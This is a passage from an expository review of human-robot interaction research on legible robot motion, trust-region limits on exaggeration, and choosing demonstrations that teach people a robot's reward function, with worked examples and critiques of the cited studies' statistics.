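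They designed the videos to differ only in the shape of the path. HERB's timing, elbow, fingers and hand opening were the same in both videos, and its wrist turned as a human wrist does during a reach. They cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes, and slowed the videos down so that people's reaction times would matter less.

Separate groups judged predictability and legibility. In the predictability groups, people learned the goal, imagined the path, drew it, watched the videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched the path they had imagined. In the legibility groups, each person watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

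The legible paths scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation between people. The scoring was harsh on wrong guesses, since anyone who guesses wrong early learns the right goal when the hand arrives. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the chance of a correct guess at each moment, and it was higher for the legible path throughout.

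The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB and weaker for the human. People who watched the human were usually right but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations about human movement that a small oddity makes them less confident. They conclude that a human-like character needs a smaller β.

The results for predictability were weaker. Overall, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to what they had imagined, again a small effect. Most of the solid evidence comes from the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the results for the human as support, but the adjusted p-value they print is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint. For HERB, the legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the supposedly predictable one.

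### What HERB means for choosing C

In the planner's model, HERB's motion became less predictable as it became more legible. The people watching did not find it less predictable, because many had expected the hand to curve. The exaggeration did make the robot's path longer.

This affects the trust region because β limits C, and C may be a poor measure of what people find natural. A limit based on straight lines would have stopped HERB from taking paths that people found natural, and might have allowed others that they found odd. The legible path still helped people recognise HERB's goal despite the poor C, but a single scene with two objects is weak evidence.

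A designer should therefore find out what people expect before deciding how far to depart from it. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a way to do this without specifying a cost function. The designer asks people to demonstrate the motion they would choose or endorse for a known goal in a particular setting. A statistical model fitted to the demonstrations then assigns each possible robot path a probability, and a more probable path counts as more predictable.

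Demonstrations take effort, and a person may not be able to show how a robot with an unfamiliar body should move. Pagliarani and colleagues would therefore also let people watch the robot and interrupt or correct it. A second model estimates the probability that a given path will run without anyone stepping in. Multiplying this by the first model's probability favours paths that people both expect and tolerate. If, as is usually assumed, a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, the negative logarithm of the product could serve as C.

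They propose the method without testing it. They warn that the estimate depends on whom the designer asks, how, and in what setting, and recommend checking it against new situations and how surprised people say they are. Dragan notes that expectations also shift as people get used to a robot. A value of C measured on the first day may therefore be out of date after a month.

### How much exaggeration people tolerate

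To find the best size for the trust region, Dragan and Srinivasa went back to the dot, whose C they had reason to trust. They recruited 320 people and kept 297 after removing incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one 28-second video of the dot heading for one of two goals. The videos used seven values of β, the lowest of which allowed no exaggeration, while the others doubled from 10 to 320. As before, people stopped the video when they felt confident, and earlier correct answers scored higher.

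The size of the trust region explained about 20% of the variation in scores, compared with 2% for the type of path in the earlier study. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average score was highest at a β of 40.

Dragan and Srinivasa had expected legibility to fall again at large values of β, but it didn't fall significantly, even at 320. They attribute this to when people stopped the video. At high β, most answered at the start, when the dot veered sharply to one side, and nearly all the rest waited until the end, when it was arriving. Because people chose when to answer, the score could not measure what they thought halfway through.

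In a follow-up with 90 people, the experimenters decided when people would guess. They showed the first half of the path with no exaggeration, with β at 40 or with β at 320, then asked people to name the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence in a wrong answer counted against the path. The confidence measure and the share of correct answers were both highest with β at 40.

A test for differences in confidence among the three groups gave F(2,84) = 3.64, p = 0.03, which is moderate evidence of some difference between them. Dragan and Srinivasa also call the difference between 40 and 320 significant, but they report p = 0.45 for it, which contradicts this, so the overall test is safer to rely on.

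People also rated how strongly they believed that the dot was going to neither goal, and this belief was much stronger at 320 than at 40 (p < 0.001). Most people still named the right goal at every setting, with success rates between 80% and 100%. But for a person deciding whether to reach past a robot, doubt about where it is going matters even when a forced guess would be right.

We can't take a β for other robots from this study. The value 40 is in the units of one cost, for one scene with two goals, and the dot has no arm, elbow or weight. The pattern may carry over, though. Recognition improved quickly with a modest allowance and then stopped improving, and after that more exaggeration only made people suspicious.

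### Planners with an adjustable setting

With a fixed cap, the planner in the two-goal scene always exaggerates as much as the cap allows, because the legibility gradient never reaches zero. It does this even when the goals are so far apart that the straight path would be clear. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest setting the cap, β, according to how ambiguous the scene is, as measured by the legibility score of the most predictable path. Some recent planners make a similar adjustment, but they use examples instead of an explicit cap.

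These planners use diffusion models, which engineers train by adding random noise to example paths and teaching the model to predict the noise. To produce a new path, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a smooth path is left. The new paths resemble the examples, so the choice of examples sets the style of motion.

*Legibility Diffuser*, by Bronars, Cheng and Xu, makes a diffusion planner's motion legible by combining its noise predictions for different goals, which pulls the path toward the true goal and away from the other one. The designer sets the strength of the pull by hand. This strength plays a role similar to β's, but it isn't measured in units of any cost function an observer might have in mind, and the planner doesn't check whether the scene calls for the pull.

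Shi and colleagues made the degree of exaggeration adjustable. They generated a varied set of curved paths, scored each one with their simplified observer model, and used the ranking to label the paths from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). They then trained a diffusion model to draw a path for any requested label and another to turn the path into robot actions. A designer could request 1 for shared work, a lower value when time is short, or a negative value in a contest where the robot benefits from hiding its goal.

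The labels are ranks, so 0 marks the middle of the collection. Shi and colleagues describe 0 as the most predictable setting, but the middle path isn't necessarily the one people would expect. Similarly, a label of 1 means as exaggerated as the most legible examples. The limit on exaggeration is therefore how widely the curves in the collection swing, which the designer fixed before training.

Shi and colleagues tested their planner in simulation, with no people watching the motions. The robot reached the correct block every time, and turning the dial from −1 to 1 changed the computed legibility smoothly. At the most legible setting, they compared planners using a score that adds up the distance from the other goal, giving more weight to early moments. For one of the two targets in the three-dimensional task, their planner scored 3.88, their comparison version of *Legibility Diffuser* scored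 3.85, and a standard diffusion planner scored 3.05.

The score is a reason for caution because it rises whenever the hand moves farther from the other goal, which is the behaviour a trust region exists to limit. In the two-goal example, (2, 1), which is 4.24 units from the left goal, would score higher than (1, 1), which is 3.61 units away. For the other three-dimensional target, both legible planners outscored the most legible example path, which Shi and colleagues had included as an upper bound. Only an observer could tell whether a higher score means a clearer motion or just a stranger one.

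Jacquet Crétides and colleagues adjust the exaggeration to the scene. They trained a standard diffusion planner on 200 simulated demonstrations for each task, froze it, and then trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. For each motion, the system uses the ellipse check for nearby goals to choose an add-on.

They compared three planners over 100 simulated runs. "Detachment" is the distance from the other goal, with early moments counting more, and "efficiency" rises as the path gets shorter. Both scores are relative to the training demonstrations, so 0.43 does not mean 43% efficient. These are the averages for a robot arm reaching for one of two blocks:

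| Planner | Ambiguous scene: detachment | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: detachment | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion planner | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| *Legibility Diffuser* | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Switching planner | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the ambiguous scenes, the switching planner moves away from the other block less than *Legibility Diffuser* does, and its paths are much shorter. In the clear scenes, it takes the shortest paths of the three. The pattern was the same for a wheeled robot driving to one of two goals in a room. In ambiguous rooms, *Legibility Diffuser* scored 0.02 on efficiency, compared with 0.47 for the switching planner. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild *Legibility Diffuser* because its code wasn't available, so a different tuning might have narrowed the gap.

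They also combined the two scores into one, which counts detachment more when the goals are close together and efficiency more when they are far apart. The switching planner scores slightly lower than *Legibility Diffuser* in ambiguous scenes (0.58 to 0.61 with the arm) and much higher in clear ones (0.74 to 0.43). The combined score rewards the same switch that the planner makes, so the planner's lead in clear scenes shows that the switch works as intended, but not that an observer would benefit.

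Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also treat the efficient path as the predictable one. That is reasonable for a wheeled robot in an open room, but the responses of HERB's observers suggest it may not hold for an arm. The team ran their system on a real arm, where planning a motion took about five seconds, roughly as long as with the standard planner. That wait could use up the time an early signal is meant to save. They did not test any of these motions with people either, so their results don't bear on the finding that too much exaggeration makes people suspect a robot of seeking neither goal.

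### Setting β

Before choosing a β, a designer should check whether the scene needs one. If the most predictable path already gives the true goal a high probability by the time the observer has to act, the robot should take that path. In the two-goal example, the straight path is clear enough for an observer who can wait until halfway, but a bend is worth considering if she needs to know the goal after a quarter of the reach.

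Dragan notes that when a scene is too crowded for a bend to help, a robot can still use the legibility score to choose the order of its goals. When clearing a table, for example, it could leave two neighbouring cups until each can be mistaken only for the other. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot whose motion remains ambiguous add a cue, give way or ask for clarification. They also advise more predictable motion when the robot is unsure what the people nearby will do, which suggests using a smaller β in a busy room.

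Where a bend does make sense, the designer should set β to the lowest C that reaches the goal plus an allowance, because observers become suspicious of the waste, not the total. In the two-goal example, an allowance of 1.5 gives a β of about 22.1, just enough for the bend through (1, 1). A longer reach measured with the same C would have a higher β but the same allowance. The robot's limits on time and energy need a separate constraint, since β restricts only what the observer counts as waste.

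The designer has to set the allowance by testing it on people who resemble the robot's future observers. The designer can start with no exaggeration, then test allowances that double each time, showing each group the first half of the motion. Each person then names the goal, rates their confidence and rates how likely it is that the robot is going to neither goal. Letting people stop the video themselves would hide the confusion in the middle of the motion, as it did in the study with the dot. The designer should use the smallest allowance beyond which confidence stops rising, reduce it if belief in "neither" has already begun to rise, and repeat the test whenever the robot's body, the kind of scene or the observers change.

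## Choosing examples that teach a reward function

A passenger only needs a rough sense of how much safety a self-driving car gives up to save time in order to anticipate how it will handle unfamiliar traffic. She doesn't have to be able to write down its reward function.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposes a short training phase to teach people a robot's reward function. A self-driving car drives exactly as it normally would, and a program chooses the scenes in which people watch it.

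### How the program chooses scenes

The designer starts by writing the objective as a weighted sum of features:

$$R_\theta(\xi) = \theta \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Here φ(ξ) lists the feature values of a trajectory, and θ lists their weights. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated car five features: how close it comes to the other car, how sharply it changes speed, how far it departs from its starting speed, how much it turns, and how far it remains from its goal. All five weights are negative, so a higher value of any feature lowers the trajectory's reward.

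The program also needs a list of objectives that the observer might believe in. Huang drew 1,000 sets of weights at random and treated them as equally likely at the start. For every scene, the program computes the optimal trajectory under the true weights θ* and under each candidate. It then models the observer with Bayes' rule, as in the cup example, but with sets of weights in place of cups:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_{1:n}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

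Each example $\xi_i$ contributes one factor, the probability of that trajectory if the car's weights were θ. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers normally use it to let robots learn from people, but here people learn from the robot.

The program tries every scene and picks the one that most raises the posterior on θ*. It keeps that scene, tries all the others again, and adds the one that now raises the posterior most. It stops when no scene raises the posterior any further or when it has ten examples.

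In the lane-changing example from the beginning, braking keeps the car 7 metres farther from the other car than cutting in does. If the reward function adds 1 for each metre of distance and subtracts w for each second lost, the car brakes whenever w times the delay is less than 7. The true value of w is 3, and the observer thinks it could be any whole number from 1 to 6.

| Delay from braking | What the car does | Values of w ruled out | Probability of w = 3 after this scene alone |
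|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Cuts in | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 seconds | Cuts in | 1 and 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 seconds | Brakes | 4, 5 and 6 | 1/3 |
| None (empty road) | Changes lanes | None | 1/6 |

The program picks the scene with the 2-second delay first. It then adds the one with the 3-second delay, which rules out the values 1 and 2 and leaves only the true one. The scene with the 4-second delay would have ruled out one candidate at the start but now adds nothing.

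The heavy computing comes before the selection. Huang's simulator had 21,216 scenes, so 1,000 candidate reward functions required about 21 million optimal trajectories. Once she had computed these, choosing a set of examples took less than a minute.

### Why choosing one scene at a time works

Finding the best ten of 21,216 scenes by brute force would mean comparing about $5 \times 10^{36}$ sets. A program that adds the best next scene each time avoids this, but it never reconsiders its earlier choices, so it might miss a better combination.

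Huang and colleagues show that the loss is limited if all candidates start out equally likely and each example either eliminates a candidate or leaves it in. The remaining candidates are then equally likely, so the posterior probability of the true weights is one divided by the number remaining. The true weights are never eliminated because the car's behaviour is optimal for them. Maximising the posterior therefore means eliminating as many wrong candidates as possible.

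Each scene eliminates the same candidates whenever it appears, so showing it later can't eliminate more new candidates than showing it earlier, when fewer have already been eliminated by other scenes. This kind of diminishing returns is called submodularity. A classic theorem guarantees that if we always choose the scene that eliminates the most remaining candidates, we will eliminate at least 63% as many as the best possible set of the same size.

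The guarantee covers the number of wrong candidates eliminated, not the posterior. Suppose there are six wrong candidates, numbered 1 to 6. Scene A eliminates 1, 2, 3 and 4, scene B eliminates 1, 2 and 5, and scene C eliminates 3, 4 and 6. The program picks A first and then B or C, which eliminates five candidates and leaves the true one with a probability of 50%. Picking B and C would have eliminated all six and raised that probability to 100%. The program can reach 100% by adding the remaining scene, so here its shortcut requires one extra example.

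The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to an observer who only finds some candidates less likely and never rules them out, though Huang and colleagues choose scenes one at a time for such observers too.

### A grid world with four possible objectives

In Huang's grid world, an observer watches a dot and has to work out which of the two blue squares is worth 10 points and which is worth 1, and whether grey squares subtract 10 points or none. The run ends when the dot reaches either blue square. Points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, which favors reaching a blue square quickly.

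To put numbers on this, suppose (these distances are invented) that the dot starts beside one of the blue squares. The other blue square is four steps away through the grey squares, or six steps away around them. Ten points are worth 10 after one step, 7.3 after four and 5.9 after six. Each of the four objectives then predicts a different pair of paths:

| Possible objective | Path from beside the dark square | Path from beside the light square |
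|---|---|---|
| Dark worth 10, grey costs 10 (true) | Steps into dark | Goes around the grey squares to dark |
| Dark worth 10, grey costs nothing | Steps into dark | Cuts through the grey squares to dark |
| Light worth 10, grey costs 10 | Goes around the grey squares to light | Steps into light |
| Light worth 10, grey costs nothing | Cuts through the grey squares to light | Steps into light |

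A step into the dark square fits the top two objectives equally well, so each ends up with a 50% probability. When the dot starts beside the light square, it takes a six-step path that fits only the true objective. If the light square had been worth 10 points, the dot would have stepped into it. If grey squares had carried no penalty, it would have cut through them and collected 7.3 points instead of 5.9.

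This start is informative because the dot has to give up the nearby point and then the shorter path. If it started beside the preferred reward, it would give up nothing. The grey squares also have to be in the way. If the path around them were as short as the path through them, the observer would learn much less about how large their penalty is.

An observer who doubts objectives instead of ruling them out learns a little less. Suppose she considers an objective exponentially less likely the more points the dot's path gives up under it, much as the observer of the cups did with wasted effort. If grey squares were free, going around them would give up 1.4 points, so that objective is $e^{-1.4}$, or about 0.25, times as likely as the true one. She ends up about 80% sure of the true objective, and nearly all of her remaining doubt is about the grey squares.

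### Observers who miss small differences

An exact observer eliminates every objective under which the trajectory isn't perfectly optimal. When Huang and colleagues assumed such an observer in the driving simulator, the program chose one example and stopped. In the scene it chose, every wrong objective would make the car move at least slightly differently, so a single trajectory eliminated them all.

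People can't learn this way. Two cars that both brake to let another car pass may differ by a few centimetres, and a passenger would have to notice the difference and know which weights produce it. If people did learn this way, there would also be no point in choosing scenes, because in simulations an exact observer learned the true weights even from randomly chosen ones.

Huang and colleagues therefore modelled an approximate observer, who can't tell similar paths apart. She eliminates a candidate only if its optimal trajectory is, on average, more than a distance τ (the Greek letter tau) away from the one she saw:

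$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{\theta} - s_t^{\theta^*}\rVert > \tau$$

The two terms inside the bars are the car's positions at time t under the candidate weights and under the true weights. With a larger τ, each example rules out fewer candidates, so the program has to look for scenes in which the candidates produce visibly different driving, and it usually needs several.

They also tried observers who judge similarity by the reward a path earns, and others who notice only the broad strategy, such as merging in front or behind. Some versions of the observer lower a candidate's probability without ever eliminating it. They compared five approximate observers in total.

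The value of τ is partly a guess, because Huang and colleagues had no measurements of how finely people distinguish trajectories. They tried powers of ten and kept the value that produced the most distinct examples, as long as the examples after the first raised the posterior by at least 0.1. They reasoned that real people should be teachable, but not from a single example.

Huang later simulated what happens when this guess is wrong by a factor of two. Observers who eliminated fewer candidates than the program assumed learned almost nothing from any of the sets of examples. Those who eliminated more generally learned well from the sets chosen for approximate observers. A designer who is unsure should therefore err toward assuming that people will eliminate fewer candidates.

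### The driving study

Each simulated scene shows an autonomous car and one other car on a three-lane road. The autonomous car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed. The scenes differ in the autonomous car's goal, which is either to merge right or to continue ahead, and in the other car's position and speed.

In two thirds of the scenes (14,144 of 21,216), the autonomous car can reach its goal without dealing with the other car, so its driving reveals little about how it weighs safety against time. The remaining scenes are of three kinds, each with two possible strategies. When another car is in its target lane, the autonomous car can merge in front or behind. When a car is ahead of it, it can follow or overtake. When a car is close behind, it can change lanes or speed up.

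Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups. One group watched the example chosen for the exact observer, and each of the others watched examples chosen for one of the five approximate observers. At the end, they asked everyone what the car's two possible goals had been and excluded the 30 people who answered incorrectly, which left 161.

People can't write down a set of weights or easily drive the way somebody else would, so they were tested by choosing among trajectories. The test used six new scenes, one for each strategy in the three informative kinds of scene. For each, people picked which of four possible trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct choice scored the confidence rating, and a wrong choice scored its negative.

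The group taught with the approximate observer described by the formula above scored highest, and significantly higher than the group taught with an exact observer (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five approximate observers after seeing the scores and then tested it on the same people. Most of the groups taught with the other approximate observers did little better than the group taught with the exact one. A comparison of the three ways of judging similarity gave p = 0.07.

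Showing people more examples didn't help by itself. The correlation between the number of examples they saw and how well they did was only 0.03.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether choosing scenes works better than showing random ones, like those a passenger sees while riding in the car. They recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random scenes. Because a single random set might be unusually good or bad, they generated 1,000 sets, ranked them by how much they would teach an exact observer, and used the one in the middle.

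The examples chosen for the best approximate observer did better than the random scenes, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for an exact observer seemed to do worse than the random scenes, even though in theory it contained everything there was to learn.

### Showing every strategy

Huang and colleagues then looked at which test scenes people got wrong. People tended to do well on a strategy they had already seen the car use. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. Someone who had only seen the car cut in, never merge behind, seemed to conclude that it always cuts in.

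A Bayesian observer wouldn't make this mistake. In the lane-change example, if she sees the car cut in when braking would have delayed it by 4 seconds, she rules out only w = 1. Under every remaining value of w, she still expects the car to brake if the delay is short enough, say 1 second. The people in the study appear to have learned what the car usually does instead of the trade-off it makes.

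To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" examples for each test scene, meaning those that used the same strategy. If there were none, they took the number that used the opposite strategy and made it negative. This measure correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83). But they devised the measure after seeing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation doesn't independently confirm their explanation. It also uses group averages, which usually correlate more strongly than individual scores.

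They then tested the idea on new people. They changed the program so that it maximises

$$P(\theta^* \mid \xi_{1:n}) + \nu \times (\text{number of strategies shown})$$

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is zero as long as new examples still raise the posterior noticeably, and one after that. In practice, the program first chooses examples as before. It then adds the most informative example it can find of each strategy that is still missing. This is coverage.

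Of another 63 participants, 53 passed the attention check. One group saw the best approximate observer's examples with coverage added. The other saw a random scene for each of the eight strategies, two of which were for scenes where the cars don't interact. Huang and colleagues compared both groups with the two earlier groups that had no coverage.

| Examples shown | Compared with random scenes |
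|---|---|
| Approximate observer, no coverage | Better, not significant (p = 0.23) |
| Random scenes with coverage | Not significantly better (p = 0.159) |
| Approximate observer with coverage | Better (p = 0.049) |

The approximate observer with coverage did best of the four groups and was the only one to significantly outperform the random scenes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct the p-value for multiple comparisons. Correcting for even two comparisons would require a p-value below 0.025.

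They conclude that the observer model and coverage both help, because neither was enough alone. That is plausible, but a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another don't establish that the groups differ. They report no direct comparison between the two groups with coverage, so the study doesn't show how much a designer would lose by skipping the observer model and just showing one scene of each strategy.

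The statistics for the overall test of coverage are also inconsistent, because F(1,107) = 1.82 gives a p-value of about 0.18, not the .07 that Huang and colleagues report. The reported p-value would be right if 1.82 were a t statistic, so they may have mislabelled it. Either way, the effect is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Still, coverage adds at most a handful of examples, and it guards against the most harmful mistake in the study, which was to show people only half of what the car does.

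### What people seem to be doing

If people learned only by inferring weights, they wouldn't need to see every strategy. Huang therefore considered whether they also compare a new scene with the ones they remember. She modeled a hybrid observer who expects a trajectory only if the inferred weights support it and the observer remembers an example of the car using the same strategy in a similar scene.

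Huang compared each model with the confidence ratings that people had given to the test trajectories. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for inference alone, 0.40 for memory alone, and 0.40 to 0.61 for the hybrid observers, depending on which inference model they included. The hybrids fit better, but the fit is to data she already had, and she hadn't used them to choose examples for new people. They also rely on a person sorting the scenes and strategies into types by hand, though Huang suggests that a program could do this by grouping similar trajectories. In *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (2019), the journal version of the study, Huang, Held and colleagues say that their original observer models don't fully capture how people extrapolate.

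The models also assume that the observer knows which features matter to the car. Huang simulated observers who ignored either sharp changes of speed or turning, and these observers learned much less from the selected examples. In half of the selected scenes, the car would have taken a different path if it had ignored the same feature, so none of the reward functions these observers considered could explain the path it took.

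Simulated observers who considered a feature absent from the car's reward function learned as well as before, but Huang counted them as correct whatever weight they gave that feature. A passenger who wrongly thinks the car's reward depends on turning could still mispredict what the car will do.

People in the study may well have missed changes of speed, since the examples that worked best for them also worked best for simulated observers who ignored that feature. Huang suspects that people overlooked hard braking because they were watching a video and couldn't feel it. A designer can reduce the risk of people missing a feature by telling them what the features are before showing them examples.

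### Fewer examples, and examples that respond to the learner

Huang's method depends on a list of 1,000 random candidates, and a different list might lead to different examples. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the list by working with all possible weights at once. If the robot takes one path when it could have taken another, the chosen path must score at least as high as the other under the true weights. Each such comparison gives an inequality that divides the possible weights in two and rules out one side.

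Together, the inequalities from everything the robot would do define the full set of weights that would make it behave the same way. Infinitely many reward functions explain any given behaviour (doubling every weight, for example, doesn't change what the robot does), so Brown and Niekum don't try to narrow this set further. They look for the smallest set of demonstrations that implies all of the inequalities. This is a version of the set cover problem, where the aim is to cover a collection of items with as few sets as possible. Again, a program can find a good solution by choosing the best next demonstration each time.

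Their example is a grid of six cells, one of them grey. One demonstration shows that the robot doesn't like either kind of cell and likes grey no better than white, but it doesn't rule out that the robot dislikes them equally. If the robot starts in the top right corner instead, it takes a longer path around the grey cell, and people can infer as much about its reward function from that path alone as from its full behaviour.

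They also found a flaw in an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which chooses demonstrations that shrink the volume of possible weights. If the robot demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, the weights must give both the same value. The possible weights then form a flat slice with no volume, so the method stops even though infinitely many sets of weights remain.

Brown and Niekum's learner is an algorithm that draws every logical consequence from each demonstration. The smallest possible set of examples may not suit people, since in the driving study a single example that was sufficient in theory taught them poorly.

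A later paper, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), uses the same kind of inequality but is designed for human learners. In its example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 points for crossing mud. In one demonstration, the robot takes two extra actions to avoid a patch of mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two actions. In the next, the detour would take four extra actions and the robot drives through, so the penalty for mud can't be larger than the penalty for four. A person who had seen only the first demonstration might have expected the robot to take the longer detour too. The program chooses the second demonstration because it contradicts what the person probably believes.

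An earlier study from the same line of work, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), tested demonstrations chosen this way. In three online tasks, participants were told the features and had to work out the weights by watching the robot, then predict its behaviour in new scenes. The program introduced the features gradually and took account of what the person probably expected.

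Lee and colleagues report that the selected demonstrations improved people's understanding of the ideas that came later in the sequence but worsened their understanding of the ideas that came first. They suspect that the program moved on too quickly, with no way to detect that people hadn't yet understood.

Their 2024 system therefore tests the person while teaching her. After a few demonstrations, it asks her to predict what the robot will do in a new scene. If she is wrong, it shows her the right answer and another demonstration aimed at her mistake, then tests her again. It represents her beliefs as a set of possible weights. Each demonstration or answer makes the weights that contradict it less likely, and the system can replace unlikely weights with new ones, whereas Huang's list of candidates stays fixed.

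In a user study, this approach reduced the regret in people's answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward the robot would lose by following the person's predicted path instead of its own best one, so a slightly worse path counts as a smaller error than a terrible one. The 43% measures the combined effect of the tests, the feedback, the extra demonstrations and the rest of the system, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from choosing the demonstrations well.

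The learner can also help choose the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar, who let people request particular demonstrations from the robot. A mixture of demonstrations chosen by the program and by the person gave the best results, both on objective measures and in people's own opinion. This makes sense if the program's model of the person is often wrong, because she is a better judge of which situations confuse her.

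More recent evidence also suggests that people learn little from watching a robot motion that wasn't selected to teach them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked twelve people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. Before asking for new demonstrations, it either gave no guidance, moved once according to what it had learned so far, or said which feature it was unsure about.

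Seeing the robot move helped no more than having no guidance (p = .966). Naming the feature led to demonstrations that improved what the robot learned, but the gain was small and depended on a learning method that gave extra weight to the named feature. The experimenters also made sure the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues didn't choose the movement to be informative, so their result is evidence against relying on whatever a robot happens to do, but not against selected examples.

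## Which method conveys a full objective

A person who watches a robot can be unsure both where it is going and how it weighs one concern against another. Bayes' rule covers both questions in a single line:

$$P(G, \theta \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G, \theta)\,P(G)\,P(\theta)$$

An observer who knew neither the robot's goal G nor its weights θ would have to consider every combination of the two to interpret the movement so far, ξ. Each method avoids this by assuming that she already knows one of them. A legible planner assumes that she knows the expected cost C, which takes the place of θ, and chooses motion to change only her belief about the goal. A program that selects examples takes the goal of each scene as given, such as merging right in the driving study, and chooses examples to change only her belief about the weights.

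Huang presents her framework as a generalisation of legibility that covers objectives as well as goals. The formula does carry over, but a robot that uses it to reveal its goals doesn't also convey its objective. In the legible planner's model, the observer gives a probability of one to a single cost function C and zero to every other. Bayes' rule multiplies those zeros by the likelihood of whatever she sees, so they stay zero, and no movement can teach her a different cost function. Selected examples can teach a person exactly how a robot weighs its concerns, but she may still be unable to tell early on which of two equally good cups it will take.

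### How much does the robot mind rugs?

Suppose a robot crosses rooms with square floor tiles. It loses 1 point for each step and a further w points for each rug tile it steps on. The true w is 3. The observer thinks w could be 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8, all equally likely. She knows where the robot is going in every room.

Each room with a rug has one rug tile on the direct path. The robot goes around the tile if w is greater than the number of extra steps this takes, and crosses it if w is smaller.

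| Room | What the robot does | Values of w that fit |
|---|---|---|
| No rug | Takes the direct path | 0, 1, 3, 5, 8 |
| Detour adds 2 steps | Goes around the rug | 3, 5, 8 |
| Detour adds 4 steps | Crosses the rug | 0, 1, 3 |
| Detour adds 10 steps | Crosses the rug | 0, 1, 3, 5, 8 |

The rooms with detours of 2 and 4 steps are enough to identify the true value. The first raises its probability from 1/5 to 1/3, and the second raises it to 1. If she watched the robot cross a hundred rooms without rugs, the probability would still be 1/5. A rug doesn't help either if the detour is so long that the robot would cross the rug under every candidate value.

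She gets an exact answer only because her list is short. If 2.5 and 3.5 were also on it, she couldn't rule out either, since every w between 2 and 4 predicts the same behaviour in these rooms. A room with three rug tiles in a row and an 8-step detour would separate 2.5 from 3, because the extra penalty for crossing would be 7.5 points if w were 2.5 and 9 if it were 3. But if the robot never enters such a room, the difference will never affect what it does.

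*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's algorithm and accepts any reward function under which the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, would still be optimal. By this standard, someone has learned the full objective if she can predict everything the robot would do, even if the reward values she inferred differ from the ones in its code.

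### Two equally good cups

Now suppose the observer has learned that w is 3, and the robot must fetch one of two cups from a room with no rugs. A middle aisle runs 6 steps ahead of the robot between two tables. At the end of the aisle, one cup is 4 steps to the left and the other is 4 steps to the right, so each is 10 steps from the start.

The robot goes up the middle aisle to fetch the right cup. By the end of the aisle, the cost of getting to either cup has fallen from 10 to 4. The observer knows the weights, so her C is accurate, but her posterior depends on how much closer the robot has come to each cup, and it has come equally close to both. After 6 of the 10 steps, she still gives each cup a 50% probability.

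Knowing the weights would help her if one cup were a better choice than the other. If the robot had to cross a rug tile to reach the left cup, it would lose 13 points on that trip and 10 on the trip to the right cup. If it were free to fetch either, it would choose the right cup, and she could predict this before it moved. In the formula, her knowledge of the objective changes the prior P(G). But if both trips lose the same number of points, or if a customer has asked for a particular cup, she can't tell from the weights which one the robot will fetch.

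Legible motion does help here. A second aisle runs along the far side of the right-hand table, 5 steps to the right of the start. By this route the robot needs 12 steps to reach the right cup and 20 to reach the left one. After 3 steps to the right, a robot going to the right cup is on course to waste 2 steps, while one going to the left cup would have to turn back and would waste 6. If each wasted step makes a goal less likely by a factor of $e$, the left cup is $e^{-4}$ times as likely as the right one, so the observer gives the right cup a probability of 98%. In the middle aisle, she would have had to wait for the robot to turn at the end to learn its goal.

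### Mistaking exaggeration for a preference

The 98% applies to an observer who knows that the robot cares only about steps and rugs. Suppose a newcomer thinks the robot might also dislike the floor in the middle aisle. She considers the same five values, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8, as the penalty for using that aisle. The true value is 0.

She watches the robot take 12 steps to the right cup when 10 would have been enough. If she assumes that it moves efficiently, the penalty for the middle aisle must be more than 2 points, so she rules out 0 and 1. The first observer made the same inference correctly when the robot took two extra steps to avoid a rug, but this time it rules out the true weight. An observer who assumes efficiency will never rule out the robot's true weights if the robot shows only optimal behaviour. Exaggerated motion removes that guarantee.

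The newcomer now expects the robot to stay out of the middle aisle, so she may decide it is a good place to stand.

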